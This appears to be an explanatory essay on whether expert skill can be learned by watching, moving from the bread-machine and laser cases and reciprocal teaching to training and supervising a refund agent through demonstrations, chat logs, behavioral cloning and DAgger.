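Management researchers have long disputed whether someone can learn an expert's skill by watching and then build it into a machine. In *The Knowledge-Creating Company* (1995), Ikujiro Nonaka and Hirotaka Takeuchi described a team developing a home bread-making machine. The first prototype made poor bread, and a master baker could not tell the team what they needed to know. One developer apprenticed herself to him and noticed that he twisted the dough as well as stretching it. Nonaka and Takeuchi called this the secret of tasty bread. They claimed that the team had made the baker's tacit knowledge explicit and put it into the machine and its manual.

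Gourlay, in *Conceptualizing knowledge creation*, doubts that the twist was the secret. He argues that the taste of bread depends on the ingredients, how the dough matures and the baking, not on kneading. Nonaka and Takeuchi described the problem sometimes as taste and sometimes as kneading. If it was taste, the team probably solved it by accident while changing other things. If it was kneading, the developer may well have seen something important, but their book gives too little detail to be sure.

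Gourlay also denies that any knowledge passed into the machine. He uses Collins and Martin Kusch's distinction between mimeomorphic and polimorphic tasks. People can do mimeomorphic tasks in only one way, as a machine would, but they nearly always have to do polimorphic tasks in various ways. Making bread involves both. In Gourlay's view, the designers replaced the baker's job with a different one that a machine could do.

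Collins and Ribeiro (2007), in *The bread-making machine*, tested the claim by making bread with and without a machine and comparing the actions involved. They found that the machine imitated the mechanical side of only a few of the baker's actions. Its users made up for the rest, so Collins and Ribeiro called it a "social prosthesis". According to Collins's later account, the machine could not take over judging whether a finished loaf was acceptable, which he counts as collective knowledge.

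The story may still be an example of a watcher seeing what an expert could not explain, though Gourlay's doubts make it a weak example. The claim about the machine looks wrong. A company could make a similar mistake about an agent whose refunds nearly all turn out well because staff quietly handle the unusual cases themselves.

### Why watch, if someone could write it down?

The general argument for observation has three premises: experts aren't aware of everything they do, a watcher can notice some of what they leave out, and the watcher must already know what to look for. If all three are true, observation conveys more than instruction, but only to a learner with some preparation. Much of the evidence comes from a few cases that Collins chose and interpreted himself, and Pinch (2013) questions some of his examples and the conclusions he draws from them.

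Collins found an unusually detailed article on building a laser, with scale drawings, photographs, part numbers and instructions for making a special tool. It was close to the longer manual that critics usually ask for when they hear that experts don't know everything they do. An American laboratory set out to follow the article. The builders first telephoned the authors to check the tolerances, and after the call they decided to make the electrodes from graphite instead of aluminium. Collins doesn't report whether their laser worked.

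The next edition of a manual should include any relational knowledge its authors passed on by telephone, and Collins accepts that people can make such knowledge explicit a bit at a time. But somebody has to find out which sentence is missing, usually when a learner fails or a visitor asks about something odd. Writing down everything wouldn't help, because the reader could not tell the length of the lead from the many facts that made no difference.

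Observers also miss things. Many visitors to laser laboratories went home and failed, even when their hosts had hidden nothing. Some people also succeed without an expert to watch. In July 1999 an Australian group briefly reported its own replication of the sapphire result, using tungsten wire. Watching an expert may therefore save time more often than it is essential. But Collins describes visitors who pick up a useful habit from their hosts when neither side knows that it matters. An agent that imitates recorded work could do the same, as long as the habit left some trace in the record.

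The laser study gives some support to the idea that observers need to know what to look for. A scientist at Origin saw that another laboratory's laser depended on the inductance of its transformer, which people then thought insignificant, and he said he could see this only because of previous experience. But the developer who noticed the baker's twist had come to the baker as an apprentice. Collins also compares the visiting physicists to anthropologists, who can see what a group takes for granted because it is strange to them. A stranger may therefore be better at noticing an odd habit, but finding out whether the habit matters takes experience or a test.

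The Glasgow physicists could test whether a detail mattered by changing the thread or the grease and measuring Q again. The refund desk has no test as quick. Suppose an agent notices that some refunds go onto gift cards and wonders whether this matters. It could send the next few to the original payment method, but a wedding guest whose gift was returned would probably not write to the desk after seeing the money come back, so the agent might not find out that the change mattered.

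## Cognitive apprenticeship: from reading lessons to training agents

A newcomer who sees Marta pause over a delivery photo has to guess why, unless Marta tells her. Cognitive apprenticeship is a teaching method in which experts think aloud while they work, help the learner try the same work, and withdraw the help as she improves. Collins, Brown and Newman proposed it for teaching reading, writing and mathematics in *Cognitive Apprenticeship* (1986), a report that became a book chapter in 1989. (Allan Collins, a cognitive scientist, is not the Harry Collins who studied lasers.) The three took many of their ideas from Lave's account of the tailors, but thought schoolwork needed something extra.

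### Why reading is harder to watch than tailoring

Nearly all of a tailor's work is visible, so the apprentice can watch the master fold a cuff and the master can see the apprentice's mistakes. A crooked seam also shows roughly where the sewing went wrong. Collins and colleagues pointed out that mental work usually lacks both advantages. A teacher can't see how a pupil arrived at a bad summary, and the pupil can't see how the teacher would have written a better one. *Cognitive Apprenticeship*, a later version of the argument published by the American Federation of Teachers, draws the same contrast using the example of children who watch their parents sow and harvest crops.

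Refund work is more like reading than tailoring because the result doesn't show the thinking behind it. A $240 refund with the reason "goodwill" looks the same whether the colleague studied the photo for ten minutes or never opened it.

The remedy is for the expert to say what she is thinking. A reading teacher might read the text in one voice and give her thoughts in another, including her guesses about what comes next and the points where she gets lost. Pupils who have only seen finished essays tend to believe that good writers write smoothly. A teacher can correct that by planning an essay in front of them, including the false starts. But when Marta thinks aloud, she can only report the thoughts she notices, and the laser builders' experience suggests that she will leave things out.

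Collins and colleagues also wanted teachers to choose the tasks. In a workshop, apprentices practise whatever the day's orders require, and Collins and colleagues called this "one of the great inefficiencies of traditional apprenticeship". The meat cutter who spent years at the wrapping machine is an extreme case. At the refund desk, a newcomer might see forty chipped mugs in a day and no wedding presents. A teacher would pick out a $14 mug, which the customer keeps, and then a $16 one, so that the newcomer learns where the rule stops applying.

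### The six methods

The first method is modelling, in which the expert does the task and explains it while the learner watches. Marta might handle the broken lamp and say that she opens the photo first because it sometimes shows that the box was already crushed. The learner gets a picture of the whole job before trying any of it, which later helps her understand corrections.

In coaching, the learner does the work and the expert comments on that attempt. For example, Marta might point out that the newcomer has just asked for a photograph from someone who has been a customer for ten years.

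Scaffolding is support that lets the learner do a task she couldn't yet do alone. It can be an object, such as short skis for beginners or a set of cue cards for planning an essay. The teacher can also do the hardest part of the task herself. She has to know fairly precisely what the learner can't do, or her help will be for the wrong thing. Fading means removing the support bit by bit.

Articulation means having the learner explain her reasoning, for instance by asking her why she refunded one broken vase but not another. In reflection, she compares how she worked with how an expert did. The mathematician Alan Schoenfeld led his class in reflection by going back over solved problems and picking out the decisions that had mattered. Exploration comes last, when the learner chooses her own problems. A newcomer at the desk might notice that one model of lamp keeps arriving broken and try to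 find out why.

### Pupils who took turns as the teacher

The best-known of the three examples in the 1986 report is reciprocal teaching, a method for teaching reading comprehension. Palincsar and Brown tried it in *Reciprocal Teaching of Comprehension-Fostering and Comprehension-Monitoring Activities* (1984) with pupils, mostly seventh graders, who could read a text aloud well enough but understood little of it.

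The teacher and pupils silently read a passage, usually one paragraph. Whoever is leading in the teacher's role then asks the others a question about the main point and summarises the passage. The group works out anything unclear together, and if the text hints at what comes next, the leader makes a prediction. Another member of the group then leads for the next passage. The four activities (questioning, summarising, clarifying and predicting) also let readers check their own understanding, since someone who can't summarise a paragraph probably hasn't understood it.

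Transcripts of one pupil, Charles, show how the adult withdrew her help. On the first day he could not form a question about pit vipers, so she made one up for him to repeat, and he struggled even with that. On day 4 she waited until he had most of the parts of a question, then put them together. By day 7 she only had to suggest that he begin with "What happens when". On day 11, when he asked two good questions at once, she told him to ask one at a time, and by day 15 he needed no help.

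With Sara, a stronger pupil, the teacher reduced her help and also raised her demands. She accepted fill-in-the-blank questions at first, then asked for questions about the main idea, and later for questions in Sara's own words.

In the first study, an adult worked with two pupils at a time for about half an hour a day over some 20 days. Every day each pupil also read a new passage alone and answered ten questions from memory. The six pupils who received reciprocal teaching at first scored 40% or below. Within 12 days, five of them reached a steady 70% to 80%, close to the 75% scored by a group of average readers. The sixth rose from 10% to 50%. All six kept their gains eight weeks later.

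Three comparison groups, also of six pupils each, improved little. In one, a teacher had shown the pupils how to find the answers in the text. The pupils who had taken turns as teacher also improved from about 20% to 60% on tests in their ordinary science and social studies lessons, where nobody told them that the tests belonged to the study.

In the second study, volunteer teachers used the method with 21 pupils in four existing reading groups of four to seven. The pupils' scores rose from about 40% to about 80%, then fell roughly five points over the following eight weeks. In an earlier pilot, pupils' scores had dropped from 85% to 60% after six months, but one day of renewed lessons brought them back to 85%.

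These are large gains for children who had fallen years behind, and the daily tests measured what they could do alone. But the groups were tiny, and Palincsar taught the lessons in the first study herself. Two of that study's comparison groups joined six months after the others. No group received the same lessons with the help kept in place throughout, so we can't tell from the results how much the fading contributed.

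### What happened when more schools tried it

Later studies found smaller effects. Rosenshine and Meister reviewed the experiments in 1994 and reported effect sizes, the difference between two groups in standard deviations (a measure of how widely pupils' scores vary). The median was 0.88 on tests the experimenters had written and 0.32 on standardised tests, possibly because the experimenters' tests resembled the lessons more closely.

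*Reciprocal Teaching*, a review of 19 studies, found mostly non-significant results for below-average pupils, although the method became famous for helping weak readers. Results were more often significant when teachers directly explained the four activities before starting the dialogues. A 2010 report from the US government's What Works Clearinghouse, also titled *Reciprocal Teaching*, found mixed effects on adolescents' comprehension.

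The largest recent test, *Reciprocal Reading effectiveness trial* (Torres Blas, Forsyth and colleagues, 2026), took place in 295 English primary schools. It evaluated a version in which small groups met twice a week for at least 12 weeks, on top of their normal reading lessons. The effect on overall reading was 0.06 standard deviations, about half what an earlier, smaller trial found. If the lessons did nothing, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 12% of the time. The Education Endowment Foundation, which funded the trial, counts the result as one month of extra progress and calls the programme promising in its summary, *FFT Reciprocal Reading*. Pupils seem to have improved at understanding sentences but not at understanding whole passages, which was the main aim.

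Some schools in the comparison group were using other reading programmes, which may have made the benefit look smaller. Even so, a company shouldn't expect a method to produce the 1984 results just because it has the same steps. A practised researcher watching two children can judge when to stop helping more easily than a busy teaching assistant with a group of eight.

Teachers can withdraw help too late as well as too early. *Agentic AI and Pedagogical Best Practice* (2026) discusses this as the "fading problem", which affects both human teachers and AI tutors. Because an AI tutor keeps adapting to the pupil, it is hard to judge when to withdraw its help, and the pupil may come to depend on it. In *Observing Without Doing* (2025), students often used a language model's solutions as expert examples but seldom went on to practise with less help. The paper calls this "pseudo-apprenticeship".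 The surgical residents at the second console were in a similar position, though not by choice.

Help can also hinder someone who no longer needs it. Educational psychologists call this the expertise reversal effect. A worked example that helps a beginner can slow down a more advanced learner, who has to follow explanations of things she already knows.

### Using the six methods on an agent

Some research that combines cognitive apprenticeship with language models gives the model the expert's role. *From Answer Givers to Design Mentors* (2026) uses the method to make a model behave more like a mentor. But *STRETCH the Boundaries* (2026) describes a growing body of work that applies scaffolding to the models themselves, including SMART, in which a large model gives selective hints to a smaller one. None of this work tracks a company that gives an agent more freedom in stages and measures the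 errors at each stage. Applying the six methods to a refund agent is therefore a proposal, and some of them carry over better than others.

Modelling carries over well to training agents. Marta could work through thirty refunds and write down her reasons, choosing cases on both sides of each limit. Software would then put the relevant cases into the agent's input, or engineers would fine-tune the model on them. Thirty cases with reasons might be more useful than thousands of old tickets with "goodwill" entered as the reason, although the work would take Marta perhaps two days.

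In coaching, the agent drafts refunds on live tickets, and a colleague corrects the drafts and explains why. Old tickets can't supply these corrections because the mistakes in them are other people's. The DAgger algorithm applies a similar idea to imitation learning by asking an expert what to do in the situations that the learner's own actions lead to. Coaching only works if somebody saves the corrections in a form that the agent will see again.

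Scaffolding an agent can mean either guiding its work or restricting what it is allowed to do. A checklist in the agent's input, with a line such as "Is this a wedding present?", can improve its draft. Limiting its permissions, such as by allowing it to draft refunds but not issue them, doesn't change the draft but prevents a bad one from costing money.

Articulation is less reliable. The desk can have the agent give a reason with every draft, and Marta may spot a wrong rule behind a correct refund. But the model generates the reason the way it generates any other text, so the reason may not describe what determined the decision. Marta would learn more by changing one detail of the ticket, such as the price, and seeing whether the draft changes as it should.

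To practice reflection, the agent could draft an answer to a closed ticket before seeing how Marta handled it, then compare the two. A coding agent can similarly attempt an old change and compare its version with the one the team accepted. Exploration should probably come last here too. An agent that looks for patterns in breakages and suggests telling the warehouse can do little harm, as long as a person decides whether to send the message.

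### Three hundred drafts without an error

The desk has to decide when to stop checking every draft. Suppose a colleague has reviewed 300 of the agent's drafts and found no errors. If the agent's true error rate is p, and errors occur independently, the chance of 300 clean drafts is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. For an error rate of 1%, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, and a higher rate would make a clean run less likely. The desk can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of clean drafts gives approximately the same limit. With one error in the 300, the limit would rise to about 1.6%.

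Whether a 1% error rate is good enough depends on the size of the refunds. In a month with 1,000 refunds below $15, it would mean about ten mistakes, costing less than $150 altogether. The same rate on refunds above $200 would cost much more, so Marta should keep checking those.

The calculation assumes that future cases will resemble the 300, and at the refund desk they often won't. If the reviewers checked the drafts in September, they saw no Christmas presents, and the agent could do badly on those in January. The sample also contains few rare cases. If one refund in a hundred is for a wedding present, it includes about three. Even if all three drafts are correct, the error rate on wedding presents could be up to 63%, at the same level of confidence. Getting 300 of them would take about 30,000 refunds, so it makes more sense to write some test cases or keep a person on that category.

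Reviewers also have to catch the errors. If they miss half of them, a clean run of 300 drafts only puts the true error rate below about 2%. A tired colleague who has just read 200 good drafts in a row may well miss more than half. The desk could estimate how many errors reviewers miss by adding a few deliberately wrong drafts to the pile.

A desk can also get a clean run by luck if it restarts the count after each error without changing the agent. An agent that gets 1% of its drafts wrong will take about 1,900 drafts, on average, to produce 300 clean ones in a row. The desk should fix the number of drafts beforehand and count every error in them.

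With these precautions, a reasonable first step would be to let the agent issue refunds below $15 by itself after 300 clean drafts of that kind, with a colleague checking a random one in ten. If the error rate later rose to 5%, the colleague would find the first mistake after 200 refunds on average, and the desk could go back to reviewing everything. Evidence would also build up more slowly, since the agent would have to issue about 3,000 refunds for 300 to be checked.

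### When the learner stays the same

Charles changed while his teacher withdrew her help, and by day 15 he could do alone something he could not do on day 1. An agent whose parameters and saved notes stay fixed does not change between draft 1 and draft 300. Even if a colleague clearly corrected draft 40, the agent is likely to make the same mistake on the next similar ticket unless someone stored the correction where the agent will receive it.

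Fading then changes only the supervision. It can still be sensible, because after 300 drafts the desk knows more about the agent than it did at the start. But this is closer to testing a new machine than to teaching a pupil, and it gives the desk no reason to expect the agent to improve with experience.

It also affects which support the desk should remove. A pupil can give up her cue cards once she has learned to ask herself the questions on them, but a fixed agent that loses its checklist just has less information. The desk should usually keep the checklist and reduce the reviewing. It should still cut needless lines from the checklist, because models recall information less accurately as the input grows and because a needless line can do damage, for instance if it leads the agent to ask every customer about weddings. The desk can find such lines by running the same tickets with and without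 them.

If the desk does save corrections as notes, or has engineers fine-tune the model on them, the agent changes and becomes more like a pupil. But the 300 clean drafts then came from an earlier version. A note that corrects drafts about wedding presents might introduce errors in drafts about birthday presents. Before relying on the old result, the desk could test the new version on the same 300 tickets and on some it hasn't processed before. It would need to repeat this test whenever the supplier replaced the underlying model, even if the desk itself had changed nothing.

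A fixed agent won't drop from 85% to 60% over six months, as the pilot pupils did, but it also won't adjust to changes at the desk. If Marta raises her limit from $200 to $250, the agent will keep referring $220 refunds to her until someone edits its notes.

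## Customer-support chats: passing on the best workers' habits

Marta would need about two days to work through thirty refunds and write down her reasons. A large support department already has millions of saved conversations, though mostly without the reasons. The best-known evidence that such records can pass on skill comes from Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*. The three economists studied 5,172 customer-support workers at a software company, which gave some of them an AI assistant that had learned from past chats. Access to the assistant raised the number of problems a worker solved per hour by 15% on average. (A 2023 draft by Brynjolfsson and colleagues gave 14%, for 5,179 workers.)

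The company introduced the assistant mainly in the autumn of 2020 and the following winter. It ran on GPT-3, a now outdated model that OpenAI released two years before ChatGPT.

### How the assistant learned

The company sells business software to small and medium-sized American firms. Its support workers, most of them in the Philippines, answer technical questions by chat. A chat took about 40 minutes, and workers spent most of that time finding out what was wrong. According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, the best support workers tend to ask more questions before they offer a solution. This takes longer at first but keeps them from solving the wrong problem.

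In the 1980s, engineers would have interviewed those workers and turned their answers into hundreds of if-then rules. *The Economics of Generative AI* (Brynjolfsson and Li, 2024) notes that such "expert systems" had limited commercial success. The assistant's developers instead fine-tuned GPT-3 on old support conversations labeled with their outcomes, such as whether the worker had solved the problem and how long it took. They also gave extra weight to conversations by workers the company considered top performers.

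Suppose top performers wrote 20 of every 100 chats and the developers count each of those three times. The 20 chats then count as 60, alongside 80 from everyone else, so they make up 43% of the training material instead of 20%. The model's predictions move toward the way top performers write, and nobody has to work out what they do differently. But the extra weight applies to whole chats, so a friendly phrase that good workers happen to use gets as much of it as the question that solved the problem.

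The developers then trained the model further to prefer replies that showed empathy, pointed to suitable documentation and avoided unprofessional language. Some of its politeness therefore came from the developers' preferences rather than from the top performers.

During a chat, the assistant showed the worker suggested replies, such as "Happy to help you get this fixed asap", and links to the company's technical documentation. Only the worker saw the suggestions, and she could use, change or ignore them. The assistant suggested nothing on topics with too few past chats to learn from.

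### Who got faster

The company began with a randomised pilot of about 50 workers in August 2020. The researchers could identify the 22 who received the assistant but had no information on the control group, so most of their evidence comes from the rollout that followed. Two trainers taught everyone in small online sessions, and the budget limited the number of licences, so members of the same team got access at different times. The share of the average team with the assistant rose from 5% in October 2020 to 70% by January 2021. In all, the researchers observed 1,636 workers using it.

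This let Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare the change in workers' results after they got the assistant with the change in other workers' results over the same months. Simply comparing workers with and without the assistant would have exaggerated its benefit. Workers with it solved 2.5 problems an hour and those who never had it solved 1.7, but the first group had already solved 2.0 before getting it. After adjusting for such differences and for experience, the researchers estimated the gain at 0.30 problems an hour.

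Most of the gain came from speed. The average chat became 3.7 minutes shorter, and workers handled more chats at once. The share of problems they solved rose by only 1.3 percentage points from 82%, an increase that could be due to chance, and customer satisfaction hardly changed. Managers had chosen who got the assistant first and might have favoured workers who were already improving, so the researchers repeated the analysis with the date each worker's team started using it. The estimated gain was larger.

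The least skilled fifth of workers solved 36% more problems per hour, while the most skilled fifth showed no significant change. New workers with the assistant took two months to reach 2.5 problems an hour, compared with eight to ten months for those without it.

### Practice or just facts

The assistant could have produced these gains without passing on anyone's habits, since clicking on a ready-made reply is faster than typing the same reply. But the content of workers' messages also changed after they got the assistant, and it changed most for less skilled workers. The researchers scored how similar the most and least skilled workers' chats were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. The score rose from 0.55 to 0.61 among workers with the assistant and stayed flat among those without it. That rise is substantial, since a skilled worker's own chats from before and after scored only 0.67 on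 the same scale. It doesn't show that the less skilled workers had learned anything, because the assistant wrote some of the text. The topics may also have shifted, and the researchers call this result only suggestive.

Outages give better evidence of learning. The assistant sometimes failed for minutes or hours, once because an engineer crashed it with a load test. During outages, workers who had used it for three months still finished chats faster than they had before getting it. After only one month of use, they were hardly faster during outages. The improvement appeared among workers who had followed the assistant's suggestions closely from the start, but not among those who had mostly ignored them.

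Following a suggestion and seeing how the customer reacts resembles coaching, since the advice is about the current chat. The company's human coaches offered less help, holding one meeting a week and often just telling a worker that her chats took too long. The estimates from outages are imprecise because outages were rare, and the researchers knew only how long those chats lasted, not whether the worker had solved the problem. Workers who followed the advice may also have been more eager to learn to begin with. The newcomers' fast progress doesn't prove that they learned, because, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out in an earlier draft, it could also come from merely following suggestions.

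Better search is harder to rule out as an explanation, because the assistant linked to help pages and saved the most time where workers would most need them. Chats about moderately rare problems became 14% shorter, compared with about 10% for the most common topics, which workers already knew well, and 11% for the rarest problems, where the assistant had little to learn from. Workers can remember a help page during an outage, so the outage result shows that they retained something, but not whether it was facts or habits.

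Some of the improvement was also better English, especially among workers in the Philippines, and GPT-3 could write fluent English before it was trained on any support chats. The study compares workers who had the assistant with workers who didn't, so it doesn't show what GPT-3 would have achieved without the old chats. The top performers' conversations probably contributed something, given how the less skilled workers' messages changed, but nobody can say how much of the 15% is due to them.

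### Whose chats to copy

Support chats suit this kind of learning unusually well. Workers and customers communicate in text, and the company records whether the worker solved the problem. The same problems also recur often. Two topics (payroll and taxes, and account access) made up half of all chats, and 16 topics made up over 90%. The software changed little during the study. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that in a faster-changing business, an assistant could promote outdated practices from its training data.

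The company also sent each customer to whoever was free, so better results probably reflected skill rather than easier cases. At the refund desk, though, everything above $200 goes to Marta. Her cases are harder and probably take longer, so a ranking by speed might put her last and give the least weight to the person everyone else asks for help. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, describe a similar complication at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. Its software matches customers to support workers partly by the workers' past performance, so the best workers may get different problems.

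The choice of outcomes also affects which habits a model learns. A colleague who refunded everyone immediately would have short chats and happy customers, and a model that learned from her would give refunds too readily. Some good habits would earn no extra weight. For example, telling the warehouse that a product keeps arriving broken doesn't improve the chat in which somebody noticed the problem. However, an assistant could easily learn not to offer a discount in a first reply, since every first reply follows that rule.

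The desk could reduce these problems by comparing colleagues only on similar cases and by having Marta read a sample of the highest-scoring chats before anyone trains a model on them. She would recognise an improper refund even in a chat the customer had rated five out of five.

### What the best workers may lose

The most skilled workers at the software company gained almost nothing from the assistant, and the quality of their work fell slightly, as they solved a smaller share of problems and their customers were less satisfied. Even so, they followed its suggestions more often over time, and this increase was as fast as everyone else's. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the suggestions may have distracted them or tempted them to accept an adequate reply when they could have written a better one.

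This could eventually harm the assistant too. If top performers increasingly send its suggestions, their new chats will contain fewer ideas of their own for the next version to learn from. The researchers found no sign of a decline, but their study covered only the assistant's early months. The effect would matter most when customers brought problems that nobody had solved before.

Top performers may also lose money. Managers estimated that bonuses, which depended on targets such as chats per hour, made up 20% to 40% of a typical worker's pay. The managers said that companies commonly raise a target when too many people reach it. A top performer could therefore face a higher target because her old chats had helped her colleagues become faster, even though she was no faster herself. The researchers had no pay data, so they could not check whether this happened. They estimated that the company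 could handle the same number of problems with 12% fewer hours of work.

When a company trains models on its chats, a good worker provides training material as well as solving customers' problems, but her bonus covers only the problems she solves. In the earlier draft, Brynjolfsson and colleagues ask whether and how companies should pay workers for this material. A company could pay a fee for each chat it uses, or pay its best workers to review the assistant's suggestions. One manager reported that some support centres already assign skilled workers to such reviews. Paying workers would not show that they had agreed to the use of their chats.

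### A larger experiment at Alibaba

Ni and colleagues used a stronger study design to test a newer assistant. For four weeks in early 2024, Alibaba gave it to a random half of 5,940 support workers, all with less than a year in the job. The workers dealt with refunds, exchanges and late deliveries, which is closer to the refund desk's work than to technical support. Alibaba had trained the assistant on past service chats, order details and customer information. It suggested what the problem was and how to solve it, but only in the opening stage of a chat.

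The gains were much smaller than at the software company. Workers with access to the assistant identified the problem 8.2% faster, but the whole chat was only 1.1%, or about six seconds, shorter. Customer ratings rose by 0.04 points on a five-point scale. The share of customers who came back within three days with the same problem, 38% on average, did not change significantly. These are averages over everyone who had access, and workers used a suggestion in only about a fifth of their chats, so the effect of using one may be larger. Both groups could already search a library of standard replies and procedures, which left the assistant less to add.

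The pattern across workers was similar. Weaker workers gained most, while the top fifth did worse: their ratings fell and more of their customers had to come back. Laziness is an unlikely explanation, because top performers in this experiment used the assistant less than others and trusted it less. Ni and colleagues suspect that the assistant interrupted top performers' routine. Workers handled almost three chats at once, and top performers who used the assistant took longer to return to each chat. But everyone in the experiment was fairly new, so the result is about the best newcomers, not people with Marta's experience.

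### If the agent answers alone

In both studies, a person decided what the customer would read. Workers at the software company followed 38% of the suggestions on average. An agent answering customers by itself would also send the other 62%. Many of those may have been good replies that the worker preferred to put in her own words, but the rest were mistakes that she caught. The early assistant could also stay silent when it had too little information, whereas an agent working alone has to reply or pass the customer to someone else.

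An agent wouldn't necessarily do worse without a person. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a review of more than 100 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two did alone. Today's models are also far more capable than GPT-3. The support agents in Shi and colleagues' tests did badly, but the AI systems that built them often failed to find the rules in the files, so the results are weak evidence of how well a model can learn habits from thousands of chats.

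A company could learn more from the suggestions its workers reject. It could ask experienced workers to judge a random sample of these suggestions without knowing which reply the customer received. If they found that one in ten would have led to a wrong refund, the agent would not be ready to answer alone, even if every accepted suggestion had turned out well.

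## Recorded computer sessions: copying office work

Much of Marta's work doesn't appear in any text, unlike a support worker's questions and answers, which are all in the chat. A recorded computer session captures what Marta does on the screen before she types anything, and engineers can train an agent to copy those actions.

A simpler option is to replay the recording. Excel's macro recorder, for example, turns a user's actions into a program that repeats them. Replaying the lamp refund would pay the next customer $240 too, unless somebody edited the program to look up the amount. Some automation software can find a button that has moved, but a person still has to specify what should differ from case to case.

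### Predicting the next click

Behavioral cloning means training a model to predict the action a person took in each recorded situation. Engineers first split the sessions into pairs of a screen and the action that followed it. In one pair, the screen might show the ticket about the broken lamp, and the action might be a click on the customer's photo. The model receives the screen and assigns a probability to every possible action, perhaps 20% to clicking on the photo and 50% to typing a reply. Training adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the recorded action in each pair, which in this example is the click.

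The quantity that training reduces is called the loss:

loss = −Σ log p(recorded action | screen)

The sum runs over all pairs in all sessions. A recorded action adds nothing to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 100%, but it adds 0.69 at 50% and 4.6 at 1%, so the largest additions come from actions to which the model gave a very low probability. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) point out in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that language models learn to continue a text by reducing the same kind of loss, but they predict pieces of text instead of clicks.

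The formula does not account for whether the refund was right. A model that learned to copy the desk's sessions perfectly would also enter "goodwill" as the reason for every exception.

### One wrong click leads to another

Suppose the trained agent takes a wrong action in 1% of steps, and a task takes 70 steps. If the errors are independent, the chance that the agent completes the task without an error is 0.99⁷⁰, or about 49%. To complete 95% of such tasks without an error, it could make only about one error in 1,400 steps.

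Some errors are harmless, since an agent that opens the wrong menu can close it again. But a cloned agent's errors often compound. Suppose two customers are called Anna Schmidt and the agent opens the wrong one's file. The next screen shows orders unrelated to the ticket. If no one on the desk made this mistake in the recorded sessions, the model has no example of what to do next, so it is more likely to make another error, which may lead to an even less familiar screen.

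Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain how bad this can get, using an earlier result by Ross and Bagnell. If the learner has an error rate of ε on the screens the expert would see, and each of the task's T steps has a cost of at most 1, the learner's total cost can exceed the expert's by up to T²ε. For 70 steps and an error rate of 1%, that is 49. If each error affected only its own step, the agent would average 0.7 wrong steps per task. If it did everything wrong after its first error, it would average about 20. Doubling the length of the task doubles the 0.7 but quadruples the worst-case bound.

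### Asking the expert about the learner's mistakes

The recordings lack examples of the screens that the agent's own errors lead to. DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, is Ross and colleagues' method for collecting such examples. Engineers train a first model on the expert's sessions, then let it work and save the screens it reaches. The expert says what she would do on each one. If the model had opened the wrong Anna Schmidt's orders, Marta would say to go back and search by order number. The engineers add these screens and her answers to the earlier pairs, train a new model on the whole collection and repeat. They keep the version that does best on a separate test. In early rounds the expert can take over some steps, because a poor model may otherwise reach screens that a better one never would.

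Ross and colleagues proved that, after enough rounds, the learner's extra loss is at most about uTε. Here T is the length of the task, ε is the lowest error rate that any single model could achieve on all the collected screens, and u is the most loss that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If Marta only has to press "back", u is small and the extra loss grows at most in proportion to T. If the wrong action has already sent $240 to a stranger, u may be so large that the guarantee is no better than the one for plain cloning.

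DAgger outperformed earlier methods in two video games, a kart race and Super Mario Bros. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program, which engineers can query as often as they like. But Marta would have to comment on 7,000 screens for one round of 100 practice refunds with 70 steps each.

These results made recordings alone look like a poor way to learn long tasks. Foster and colleagues showed in 2024 that this was too pessimistic. Ross and Bagnell had taken the error rate per step as given, whereas Foster and colleagues asked how far a model falls short of the expert after training on n recorded sessions with the loss given above. If the expert always does the same thing on the same screen, and the model is able to represent her behaviour, the shortfall is at most

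8R · log(2N/δ) / n

where R is the most that a complete task can be worth, N is the number of different ways of behaving that the model could learn, and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. If a task counts as either done or not done, R stays the same however long the task is, so a longer task need not require more recordings. If every step counts separately, R grows in proportion to the length, and so does the shortfall, but it doesn't grow with the square. This holds for models that use the same parameters at every step, as nearly all do in practice, because N then doesn't grow with the length either.

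This is because the loss measures how well the model predicts a whole session. A model that does this well will seldom depart from the expert anywhere in a session, and until it does, it meets no unfamiliar screens. In tests with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, Foster and colleagues found that the shortfall didn't grow with the length of the task. They also proved that, under these assumptions, no method of asking the expert can improve on recordings in general.

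A refund desk is unlikely to meet the assumptions, because six colleagues won't all do the same thing on the same screen. Foster and colleagues showed that when experts' behaviour varies, the number of recordings needed can again grow with the square of the length, and halving the shortfall can take four times as many. The model also can't represent a choice that depended on a telephone call missing from its input. Foster and colleagues think that asking the expert probably helps in practice, for reasons the theory doesn't yet capture.

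### Demonstrations made for training

Engineers can get pairs of screens and actions by paying people to demonstrate tasks. *OpenCUA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes AgentNet, a dataset collected this way. It contains 22,625 tasks, averaging 18.6 steps each, and covers more than 140 applications and 190 websites on Windows, macOS and Ubuntu. *Watch and Learn* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports that collecting it took six months and cost over $32,000, or about $1.45 per task.

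The recording tool ran in the background on the demonstrators' own computers. One task could produce thousands of mouse movements and key presses, so Wang and colleagues merged them into larger actions, such as typing a whole word or dragging a file. They also paired each click with an image of the screen from before the mouse began to move. By the time someone clicks a button, the pointer is already on it, and a model trained on an image from that moment could learn to click wherever the pointer was.

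A model trained on these pairs alone, from about 27,000 recordings, completed only 4.4% of the tasks in OSWorld, a widely used test with 369 tasks in ordinary desktop software. Wang and colleagues then had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write reasoning for every step, describing what had changed on the screen and what to do next. A model trained on about the same number of recordings, with this reasoning and a broader mix of training material, completed 18.5%. Their largest model reached 45.0% on a corrected version of OSWorld, but it had also trained on more demonstrations and on 8,000 sessions by other AI systems, so the result isn't due to the demonstrations alone.

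The reasoning was Claude's guess at what the demonstrator was thinking. If Marta opened a photo because she recognised the name of a careless courier, Claude might write that she was checking the damage. Such text evidently helps a model operate software, but it isn't evidence of why Marta opened the photo.

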